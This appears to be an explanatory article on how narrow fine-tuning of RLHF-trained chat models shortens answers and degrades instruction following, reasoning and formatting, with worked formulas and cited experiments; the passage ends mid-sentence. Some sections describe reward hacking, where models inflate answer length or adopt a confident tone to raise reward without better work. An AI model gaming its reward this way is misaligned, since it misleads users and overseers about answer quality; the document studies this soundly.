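# Whether narrow fine-tuning erodes the helpful answer style taught by RLHF, and what happens to answer length

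## How chat models are trained, and what narrow fine-tuning changes

A chat model is a language model trained to answer questions and carry out requests. It starts as a base model, which can only continue a text, and learns its way of answering in a later phase called post-training. A central part of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model produces answers, a second model scores them by what people tend to prefer, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The finished model usually answers at some length, explains itself, organizes its material and addresses the user's request, and these habits make up its helpful response style.

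Companies and researchers often train a finished chat model again on examples from their own field. This is called narrow fine-tuning when the examples cover only one task, domain or format. Does it erode the model's response style on unrelated requests, and what happens to the length of its answers?

When SmolLM3-3B, a small open model from Hugging Face, was asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, it wrote 155 words, including a greeting and some opening courtesies. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, then fine-tuned the model on short factual answers drawn from biomedical articles. Although this training did not involve letters or elections, the model's whole reply to the same request was now "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The reply is eight words long and breaks the lowercase instruction by starting with a capital.

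### From base model to chat model

A base model learns from a very large body of text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if completing a quiz sheet. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, uses this example to show what the next stage of training has to change.

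That step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or other models, supply example answers, and the model learns to reproduce them token by token. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss that training tries to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token of the example after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. A token to which the model already gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum. One to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the tokens that the model found least likely do most of the pulling. The tokens of the prompt normally stay out of the sum, because the aim is to learn how to answer users and there is no need to learn how to imitate them.

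Software puts each conversation into a chat template before passing it to the model. One marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the assistant's turn, where the model begins to write. A question about enzymes and a request for a letter get the same markers and differ only in their words.

The model keeps writing until it produces its end token, the special token that closes an answer. Example answers include this token, so SFT teaches a model when to stop as well as what to write. Answer length is sensitive to the end token's probability. If the token had a 1% chance at every step, answers would average 100 tokens; at 5%, they would average 20. In real models, the chance is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and rises where an answer could plausibly finish.

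The stage that gives RLHF its name follows SFT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for SFT. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and the team split the rankings into pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used these pairs, which covered 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$.

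The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each answer an even chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible under the formula. Those preferences are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons. The reward model therefore learns something like the average taste of a particular group of people.

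In the last step, which in InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts and no further human labels, the model writes its own answers and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model in training, and the first term is the average reward for its answers to prompts from the dataset $D$. The second term penalises the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model after SFT. This penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a model trained only to maximise reward ends up writing nonsense that scores highly. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms. A larger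 $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference, which leaves less room to increase reward.

The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose that after one complete sentence a chat model ends its answer with probability 0.1 and continues with probability 0.9, while a fine-tuned copy ends with probability 0.6 and continues with probability 0.4. With the original as $P$ and the copy as $Q$, the divergence is about 0.55. Swapping them gives about 0.75. The two values differ because the divergence is an average weighted by the probabilities in $P$. If both models assign the same probabilities, the divergence is zero in either direction.

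Lambert also derives the model that would maximise the RLHF objective exactly:

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. In this ideal solution, which actual training only approximates, RLHF reweights answers that the reference model could already give. With $\beta = 0.5$, if one answer scores one point above another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 7.4. No answer that was possible before drops to zero probability, so a curt reply to the letter request would become rare but still be possible.

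RLHF itself can cause forgetting, a drop in performance on tasks the new training did not target. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores fall on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They reduced these drops by mixing updates on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. This was an early use of replay, in which developers try to preserve earlier behaviour by including material that represents it in new training.

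### Copying answers and scoring answers

The run that shortened SmolLM3's letter used only the SFT loss. It had no reward model to score the results and no penalty for diverging from the initial model, meaning the finished chat model before the new training.

SFT raises the probability of a fixed answer, which necessarily lowers the probability of other answers. If the example is one sentence long, a correct and well-organised answer of five paragraphs gets no credit. RLHF scores answers the model writes itself, so many different answers can do well, and poor ones are penalised. Answers sampled from the current model are called on-policy data, and answers from any other source are called off-policy. For example, training is on-policy if SmolLM3 writes ten letters and a reward model scores them, and off-policy if SmolLM3 is trained to copy ten letters written by a contractor.

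*On-Policy Distillation*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares reinforcement learning and SFT to two ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach, where the positions come from your own play but you find out only at the end whether you won. SFT is like watching a grandmaster, who shows you an excellent move every turn but in positions a novice would seldom reach. SFT therefore gives the model a signal at every token, but on text that may be quite unlike its own.

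The training objectives differ in the same way. Lambert shows that minimising the SFT loss amounts to minimising a KL divergence averaged over the fixed examples, while optimising the RLHF objective amounts to minimising one averaged over the model's own answers. An SFT dataset can therefore pull a model towards answers it would almost never have given, such as a single sentence where it would normally write a page.

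Many narrow fine-tuning runs leave most of the model's parameters unchanged. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), which freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two small matrices beside it, so a layer that computed $Wx$ now computes $Wx + BAx$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 between them. $B$ usually starts at zero, according to *BaLoRA* (2026), a later extension of the method, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when the new training begins. Training so few parameters can still change the model's behaviour substantially, because the added matrices act on every prompt, including those unrelated to the new task.

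### What "RLHF-trained" covers today

Few current chat models follow InstructGPT's recipe exactly. For example, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B* model card lists further training on 140 billion tokens of reasoning text, then SFT, then Anchored Preference Optimization, which trains the model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. SmolLM3, the model that lost its letter, was therefore trained on preferences, but not through the reinforcement learning described above.

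Other recipes are longer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages for Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models: SFT on long worked solutions, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, more SFT to combine a reasoning mode with a direct one, and reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task. The smaller models skip most of this and learn to match the larger models' outputs, a process called distillation, which takes about a tenth of the computing time. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), this distillation starts off-policy, with answers from the larger models, and then moves on-policy, with answers that the small model writes itself. By 2026 some developers were combining many specialist models into one. Lambert reports that the makers of Kimi K3 trained nine and merged them by on-policy distillation, and that DeepSeek V4 came from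 more than ten.

All the training stages change the same parameters, so "RLHF-trained" describes the finished model, and there is no separate RLHF layer that fine-tuning could remove to leave the SFT model underneath. When a fine-tuned model stops writing full answers, that change alone does not show which stage had taught it to write them. Comparing saved versions of the same model from before and after preference training can help narrow this down. Researchers also use this comparison to study preference training's tendency to make answers longer.

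### Three senses of "eroded"

The letter got shorter and worse. These are separate findings, and both are separate from the possibility that the model became less safe.

Length is the easiest to measure. Relative length is the length of the fine-tuned model's answer divided by that of the initial model's answer to the same prompt. For the letter it is 8/155, or about 0.05. A much shorter answer can still be enough. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) includes a sample prompt about who built the first artificial ice rink, with the name, place and year to be given in fewer than 487 words. The sample answer consists of three labelled items, which is all the prompt requires.

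The ice-rink prompt comes from IFEval, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues built to check automatically whether a model obeys explicit instructions. It has 541 prompts and 25 kinds of instruction, such as avoiding commas, writing at least a given number of words or using only lowercase letters. The fine-tuned SmolLM3 failed the lowercase check because of the capital P in its reply. The same eight words without the capital would have passed, though few people would accept them as a letter. IFEval detects only one way in which answers get worse, which is the second sense of erosion. Others include wrong results, missing explanations and replies that readers find less useful, and no single test covers them all.

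Answer quality can also fall while length stays the same. Shi and colleagues trained some models on both the new facts and general answers from a public dataset. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, these models wrote solutions as long as before, but their accuracy fell by an average of 4.3 percentage points.

Safety behaviour, the third sense, is the tendency to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful content. It can vary independently of the other two. A one-line refusal to help build a weapon is short and safe, while a thorough, well-structured set of instructions would be long, responsive and dangerous. When Ouyang and colleagues faced this conflict in collecting their data, they gave priority to helpfulness in training but asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A loss of helpful style is therefore weak evidence about refusals, which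 need separate tests. Shi and colleagues ran no such tests, so the letter example is evidence only about length and quality.

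## Evidence that preference training makes answers longer

Lambert compares how two versions of Tülu 3, a family of open models, answered the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The version trained only with SFT wrote four paragraphs of prose. The version that had also been through preference training began in much the same way, then added five numbered points, a list of applications and a list of challenges. Lambert considers the information similar and credits preference training with the extra structure, formatting and length. The second answer was longer even though the developers had used a preference training method designed to control length.

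According to Lambert, preference training makes answers longer because it fits a model to average taste, and average users often prefer long, complete answers to terse ones, particularly when they judge quickly. If so, narrow fine-tuning could shorten answers by eroding what preference training taught, and how much a shorter answer has lost depends on the value of the extra text.

### Answer length before and after RLHF

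*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of this effect. Earlier researchers had noticed that answers got longer during RLHF but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. Singhal and colleagues started from SFT versions of Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta. They fitted reward models to three sets of preferences and trained the Llama models against each with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

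The first dataset, WebGPT, contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange and uses upvotes as a proxy for preferences. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both the better and the worse answer, using different prompts. Preference training made answers longer on all three datasets. The table gives mean lengths in tokens, the share of the reward gain that remained when answers of equal length were compared, and how often simulated judges preferred the trained model's answer to the SFT model's.

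| Dataset | Length before PPO | Length after PPO | Reward gain at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

To find the share at equal length, the team sorted both models' answers into buckets 20 tokens wide, so that an answer of 105 tokens competed only with answers of about the same length. Within each bucket $b$, they subtracted the SFT model's average reward from the PPO model's. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers $n_b$ that it held:

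$$\text{gain at equal length} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

Dividing the result by the total rise in average reward gives the share in the table.

Suppose an SFT model writes 80 short answers that score 0 and 20 long ones that score 1, for an average of 0.2. After PPO, it writes 20 short answers that score 0.1 and 80 long ones that score 1.1, for an average of 0.9. The average rises by 0.7, but short and long answers each improve by only 0.1, or about 14% of the total gain. The rest comes from writing long answers more often.

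On WebGPT, average reward rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that gain (about 2%) remained when answers of equal length were compared. This estimate is based on little data, because few SFT answers were as long as a typical PPO answer. The team therefore repeated the calculation for a run with three times the KL penalty, in which answers averaged 120 tokens. The share rose to 15%, which is still small. The share was higher on Stack partly because the software cut answers off at about 256 tokens. The SFT model was already writing 203, so PPO had little room to gain reward through length.

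The calculation also counts every improvement that needed more words, such as an added explanation, as an effect of length, so a low share does not mean that the extra text was worthless.

A second experiment replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

$$R^*(y) = 1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

On WebGPT the target length $L$ was 156 tokens, so a 100-token answer scored 0.64 and a 156-token answer scored 1, whatever they contained. Training on this length-only reward worked about as well as training on the learned reward. On WebGPT, the win rate over the SFT model was 56% with the length-only reward and 58% with the learned reward. On RLCD, the rates were 64% and 63%.

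The most obvious explanation is that the judges preferred long answers. They were OpenAI models standing in for people, and Singhal and colleagues warn that they may favour length. AlpacaEval, a similar automatic test, did favour longer answers. DatologyAI (2026) reports in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* that correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its agreement with human votes on the Arena website from 0.94 to 0.98.

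A preference for length cannot be the whole explanation, though. On WebGPT, the model trained on the length-only reward wrote 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the model trained on the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight SFT samples for each question gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Training on the length-only reward without a KL penalty gave an average of 167 tokens and a win rate of 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty rules out easy ways of lengthening answers, such as repetition, so the model writes more descriptively instead. If so, even rewarding length alone added some useful content.

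### How reward models come to favour length

Singhal and colleagues tried to stop answers from growing longer by changing the reinforcement learning. They raised the KL penalty, rescaled the rewards, penalised long answers and left long answers out of the updates. Answers were usually shorter than under ordinary PPO but still longer than before PPO, and reward was always lower. In several runs that penalised or omitted long answers, reward did not rise at all. These results suggested that the reward models were the main cause of the growth in length.

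The preference data favored longer answers only slightly. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The reward models favored length much more strongly. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

To see how a slight imbalance became a strong bias, the team tracked each preference pair through several passes of training. The reward model's two scores stayed close together for most pairs, which suggests that it learned little from them. When the model was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, both overall and in the cases it got wrong. Length was an easy pattern to learn, and the model learned little else from the data.

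Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, had mixed results:

- On WebGPT the length correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing.
- On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62.
- On Stack the correlation fell to about zero, and accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, still well above guessing. PPO against this reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO answers 57% of the time.

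The Stack run is early evidence that preference training can improve a model without making its answers longer. But it was the only success in three attempts, and the team's explanation, that technical questions offered other easily learned features, was only a guess.

Like SmolLM3's preference training, direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. In a smaller experiment, it also lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT. In another small experiment, a reward model for harmlessness gave slightly higher scores to shorter answers, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. The growth therefore seems to come from preferences about helpfulness and does not depend on one algorithm.

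Developers have since tried to build reward models without the bias toward long answers, but some of these models favour short answers instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems with three answers each: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184, and a correct one stretched to 477. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or long. An older model preferred the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several newer ones preferred it less often when it was long, sometimes ranking a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

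On a broader set of prompts, the correlation between length and reward was 0.61 for the older reward model and 0.27 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest newer ones. A reward model that gives lower scores to long maths solutions can therefore still give higher scores to long answers on other kinds of question.

### Better answers at the same length

Answers still get longer during preference training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models raise their reward without doing better work, ranks exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common method. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), answers under ordinary PPO grew until they approached the model's maximum output length.

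Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, measured how much longer a recent chat model's answers became during training, then removed most of the increase. They trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, against the Skywork reward model. Their algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. On Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatically judged set of demanding user requests, the model's score rose from 77.2 to 90.6, while its answers grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The reward model's scores correlated only fairly weakly with length, but this was enough to double the length of the answers.

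A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for length from the reward. The trouble is that a poor answer can then make up for its quality by being short, and in the tests of Li and colleagues task performance suffered at every penalty strength they tried. They multiplied the reward by a length factor instead:

$$\hat R = R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $R$ is the original reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group. With $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward and an answer twice as long keeps about 60%. The longer answer scores higher only if its original reward is at least 25% higher. Shortening a worthless answer gains almost nothing because its reward is already near zero.

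With the rescaled reward, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 and its answers averaged 1,178 tokens, seven more than before training. The smaller Qwen3-4B scored about the same with either method (85.8 and 85.9), but its answers averaged 2,374 tokens under ordinary training and 1,377 with the rescaled reward. On AlpacaEval, ordinary training lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 40.1 to 33.9 and nearly tripled its answer length, while the rescaled reward raised the score to 44.1.

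These gains therefore did not require longer answers. However, Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training and was writing more than 1,000 tokens per answer, so the result shows only that such a model can improve without writing even more. It leaves open whether a model that writes 100 tokens per answer, like the SFT model on WebGPT, could gain as much at its original length.

Shortening answers can also do harm. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the same Skywork reward model but subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every token. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of free-form factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Runs without the penalty showed no such decline in accuracy. Accuracy on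 multiple-choice questions did not change, so the model had probably not lost the underlying knowledge.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the damage to correlated features in the reward. When a penalty reduces the reward for length, training more strongly reinforces another feature that the reward model scores highly, in this case a confident tone. They used the subtractive penalty that Li and colleagues had criticised, which may explain the different outcomes. But the two teams also used different models and tests. Li and colleagues judged their chat models on preference benchmarks, which could miss a drop in factual accuracy.

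### Padding or content

Even an answer that is too long can lose something when it gets shorter. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied this loss in *One Token Away from Collapse*. They asked chat models 40 open questions, such as how vaccines work or how Python compares with JavaScript, then repeated each question with a small restriction on wording or formatting. The eight restrictions included bans on commas, the word "the" and bulleted lists, and none required a shorter answer.

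Judge models rated how thoroughly the free and restricted answers covered the topic, with the two presented side by side in random order. With GPT-4o as judge, the restrictions lowered this rating by 17% to 48% across all seven chat models. Ten human raters, who did not know which answers were restricted, found similar losses in the three models they examined. Their ratings of coverage, correctness and helpfulness fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as their ratings of concision and readability.

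When asked to explain vaccines, Qwen-2.5-7B wrote 402 words in seven numbered steps. When it had to avoid the word "the", it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words. It was then asked to rewrite its unrestricted answer without "the", and it produced 323 words with all seven steps. The model could therefore write a full answer without the word, but did not when given the question and the restriction together.

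Longer answers might still get higher thoroughness ratings just for being longer, so the team also counted claims. GPT-4o broke each free answer into 11 to 20 factual claims, then checked whether the restricted answer conveyed each one, allowing for paraphrase. Eight questions, eight restrictions and three models gave 192 pairs of answers. On average, the restricted answers kept 49.8% of the claims and 49.0% of the length, so the shortening removed factual content, not just padding.

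The ban on bullets shows the difference between length and content most clearly, because answers written under it kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the original claims. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues treat the missing 42% as lost information, but their measure does not count any new claims in the restricted answer. Two answers written without the ban to the same open question would also differ in some of their claims, and the analysis does not include such a pair for comparison.

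The judges' ratings suggest that part of the gap arose because new claims of similar value replaced some of the original ones. Without bullets, Mistral-7B's answers were slightly longer than before and kept 59% of the original claims, but GPT-4o rated them only 3% less thorough, and a second judge rated them 5% more thorough.

The same data contain evidence of padding, because the restricted answers lost a larger share of their length than of their claims. Qwen-2.5-7B's answers kept 27% of their length and 38% of their claims under all restrictions together, and about a tenth of their length and a third of their claims under the comma ban.

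Post-training evidently created this fragility by tying full answers to particular forms of writing. The corresponding base models reacted weakly and inconsistently to the same restrictions. Their ratings fell by 8% for Llama and 11% for Mistral, and rose by 7% for Qwen. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of preference training from that of SFT. The base models' unrestricted answers were also rated lower, at about 6 out of 10 compared with 8 or 9 for the post-trained models, so their ratings had less room to fall.

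Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, took a less favourable view of long answers. They gave 12 language models factual questions from five datasets and compared the models' answers with short reference answers, most written by people. On questions from the Bing search engine, the reference answers averaged 23 tokens, compared with 128 for GPT-4o-mini and 683 for Llama-3.1-8B.

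Two of the researchers then labelled 500 answers by hand, marking what each stretch of text contributed:

- The minimal answer made up about 42% of the text.
- Additional helpful information made up about 21%.
- Irrelevant text made up about 18%.
- Explanations and reasoning made up about 11.5%.
- Conversational phrases made up about 5%.
- Repetition accounted for the remaining 2% or so.

Irrelevant text was especially common in the Phi-3 models' answers. Phi-3-mini's answers averaged over 1,200 tokens on questions with seven-token reference answers, which looks more like a failure to stop than a style people preferred.

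An instruction to provide only the minimal answer cut length by about 60% on average. Overlap with the reference answers generally improved, because the shorter answers contained less extra text and omitted only slightly more of the reference content. This test favours brevity, since the references are themselves brief, but it does show that a factual answer can be much shorter and still include the fact the user asked for. For example, when asked to convert 29 centimetres to metres, Gemma-2-9B normally explained the conversion step by step, but under the instruction it wrote "0.29".

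The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Poddar and colleagues found that irrelevant text, conversational phrases and repetition together make up about a quarter of an average answer. Another third is explanation and additional information, which is unnecessary in a unit conversion but is most of what someone wants when they ask how vaccines work. They chose questions with short correct answers, left out matters of opinion, and say their approach is poorly suited to long-form tasks, whereas Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues chose questions that call for several paragraphs.

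Removing text that looks like padding can also remove content. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for text beyond a minimal sufficient answer, counts stock openings such as "Great question!" as excess. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues told Qwen-2.5-7B to leave out such openings, its answers fell from 448 words to 113 and their rated thoroughness fell by 40%. The openings carried no information, but the model seems to have depended on them to give full answers. A model whose answers shrink after narrow fine-tuning may likewise lose both padding and content, and relative length alone is not enough to tell how much of each it lost.

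## Experiments that fine-tune chat models on short factual answers

In November 2026, Shi and colleagues published the study that produced SmolLM3's eight-word letter. They fine-tuned SmolLM3-3B, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct on short factual answers, then compared each model with its initial version on five general tests. They measured length and quality on the same requests, which is necessary to find out what answers lose when they get shorter.

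### What 9,600 short answers did to three models

Each of the three models learned two collections of facts in separate runs. One collection came from technical documents, mainly on energy and engineering. The other came from biomedical articles published between May and August 2026, after all three models were released, so most of the findings should have been new to them. One training question is how a nanoparticle carrying the drug simvastatin affected the volume of dead brain tissue after a stroke, compared with the drug alone. The answer is that it reduced the volume more.

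Each collection had 9,600 question-answer pairs. The answers in them averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made one pass through the pairs, in 300 steps of 32 pairs, and updated all the model's parameters.

The models learned the facts. On 512 questions about them in new wording, the share of correct answers rose by an average of 15 percentage points. For SmolLM3 in biomedicine, it rose from 16% to 37%. Results on the general tests were very different. The table gives the average change in accuracy over the six runs, the range, and the median answer length.

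| Test | Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Range over six runs | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obey explicit instructions | −44.9 | −61.7 to −33.3 | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 | Solve maths problems | −28.0 | −45.0 to −5.0 | 242 | 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Solve reasoning puzzles | −36.0 | −70.0 to −15.6 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ | Write short programs | −30.5 | −51.6 to −6.2 | 46 | 23 |
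| MMLU | Choose among four options | −0.4 | −2.1 to +2.8 | none | none |

Accuracy fell in every run on all four tests that required a written answer, but the size of the fall varied widely. After the biomedical training, SmolLM3 solved none of the 64 programming tasks, down from about half, and Phi-4-mini's score on BIG-Bench Hard fell from 74% to 4%. Qwen3-4B lost only five or six points in maths. With 64 programming tasks and 100 maths problems, any single score is rough, but accuracy fell in all 24 comparisons, so there is little doubt about the direction. The models are all small, at three to four billion parameters, and Shi and colleagues did not test larger ones.

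The biomedical answers were shorter than the engineering ones (about 22 tokens versus 37), and training on them did more harm to two of the three models. Over the five tests, SmolLM3 fell an average of 43 points after the biomedical training and 25 after the engineering training, and Phi-4-mini fell 37 and 24. Qwen3-4B fell about 20 points either way. This is weak evidence that shorter training answers do more damage, because the collections also differed in genre and in how much of their content the models had already learned.

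Some of the lost accuracy came from formatting. For BIG-Bench Hard, a program looks for a final answer in the model's reply and gives no credit if it finds none. It found none in 6% of replies before fine-tuning and 45% after. A person might have recognised a correct answer in some of those replies. But when the program found an answer, it was correct 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 64% after. These two percentages cover different mixes of puzzles, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the fine-tuned models also reasoned less well.

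### Why a multiple-choice test missed the damage

Scores on MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects, barely reflected any of this because of how Shi and colleagues measured them. They showed the model five solved examples and a new question, filled in the reply up to the point where the letter belongs, and took the most probable of A, B, C and D as the model's answer.

Suppose the initial model gives A a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three letters 0.10. After fine-tuning, A has 0.30, the other letters have 0.05 each, and other tokens have the remaining 0.55. The model gets the same mark both times because A is still the most likely letter, but it would now usually begin its reply with something other than a letter.

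The models don't write anything during the MMLU test, so it cannot detect whether they stop too early, skip their working or ignore a required format. The test also requires an immediate short answer, which is what the fine-tuning taught. The steady MMLU scores are good evidence that fine-tuning left the models' general knowledge largely intact, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the models still behave as assistants. A developer who checked only MMLU would have passed all six fine-tuned models as undamaged.

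### Whether short answers cause the failures

Shi and colleagues compared the loss of length with the loss of accuracy across 60 fine-tuned models. They used ten training methods, several of them designed to protect earlier behaviour, on each of six combinations of model and subject. The researchers divided each model's median answer length by that of the initial model, then calculated the rank correlation between this relative length and the change in accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was highest for the BIG-Bench Hard puzzles, at 0.84, followed by the maths problems at 0.81 and IFEval at 0.77.

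They also looked at individual answers, using only questions that the initial model had answered correctly. The table shows how often the 60 models failed these questions, by the length of the new answer relative to the old one.

| Relative length | IFEval | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.25 | 70% | 84% | 83% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 46% | 60% | 58% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 29% | 34% | 35% |
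| 0.8 to 1.25 | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Over 1.25 | 49% | 37% | 46% |

The shortest answers failed most often, but answers that had grown by more than a quarter also failed often. Failure is therefore associated with answers becoming either shorter or longer than the initial model's. Most answers that changed length became shorter, which is why the overall correlation between shorter answers and failure is so strong.

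On IFEval, a short answer could fail simply because the prompt demanded more words. This explains little of the loss. The pass rate on instructions about length fell from 59% to 48%, far less than on several other kinds:

- Formats such as sections, lists or structured data fell from 90% to 35%.
- Required opening or closing phrases fell from 90% to 13%.
- Required content such as a postscript fell from 100% to 24%.
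- Punctuation rules, such as a ban on commas, fell only from 90% to 81%.

A terse model easily passes when the prompt sets a maximum length or forbids commas. But a one-sentence reply is too short to include titled sections or a postscript, so brevity may also cause many of the failures on instructions that don't concern word count.

These results don't establish that shortening causes the loss of accuracy. The 60 models mix different training methods, and a method that changes a model less will tend to preserve both its answer length and its accuracy, even if neither affects the other. Shi and colleagues make this point too, and say that the pooled failure rates show where failures occur but don't isolate the effect of length. The difficulty of the questions may also matter. Hard problems need long solutions, so a terse model probably falls furthest short of the original length on them,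 and any weakened model is also most likely to fail on them.

Answers of similar length also failed at different rates. After standard fine-tuning, 464 replies to BIG-Bench Hard puzzles stayed close to their original length, and 27% of them were wrong. Shi and colleagues propose also training on the initial model's own answers. Models trained this way gave 877 replies that stayed close to their original length, and 11% of those were wrong. This suggests that something besides length had changed, and two other results support the same conclusion. The maths solutions kept their length but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and when Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues banned bullets, answers stayed long but lost much of their original content.

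Shorter answers probably cause some of the failures in maths, because each step a model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. A model that writes 42 words instead of its earlier 242 has far fewer steps to build on. To separate this effect from other causes, an experiment would need to teach the same facts with answers of different lengths.

### Stories and jokes that stop early

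Accuracy scores give little idea of how a shortened answer reads. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, October 2026) describes what happened to the stories and jokes of a very small chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, after it was trained on answers of a word or two.

The training data came from *Family Feud*, an American game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered a survey question. Asked what people read besides books, 49 of the 100 said magazines, 43 said newspapers and four said road signs. Jo wanted the model to reproduce this spread and answer "magazines" about half the time. Unlike ordinary SFT, the training therefore moved the probability of each answer towards its share of the survey, and it gave the first token five to twenty times the weight of later ones. The training set had about 870 questions, and training could run for up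 to 50 passes over them.

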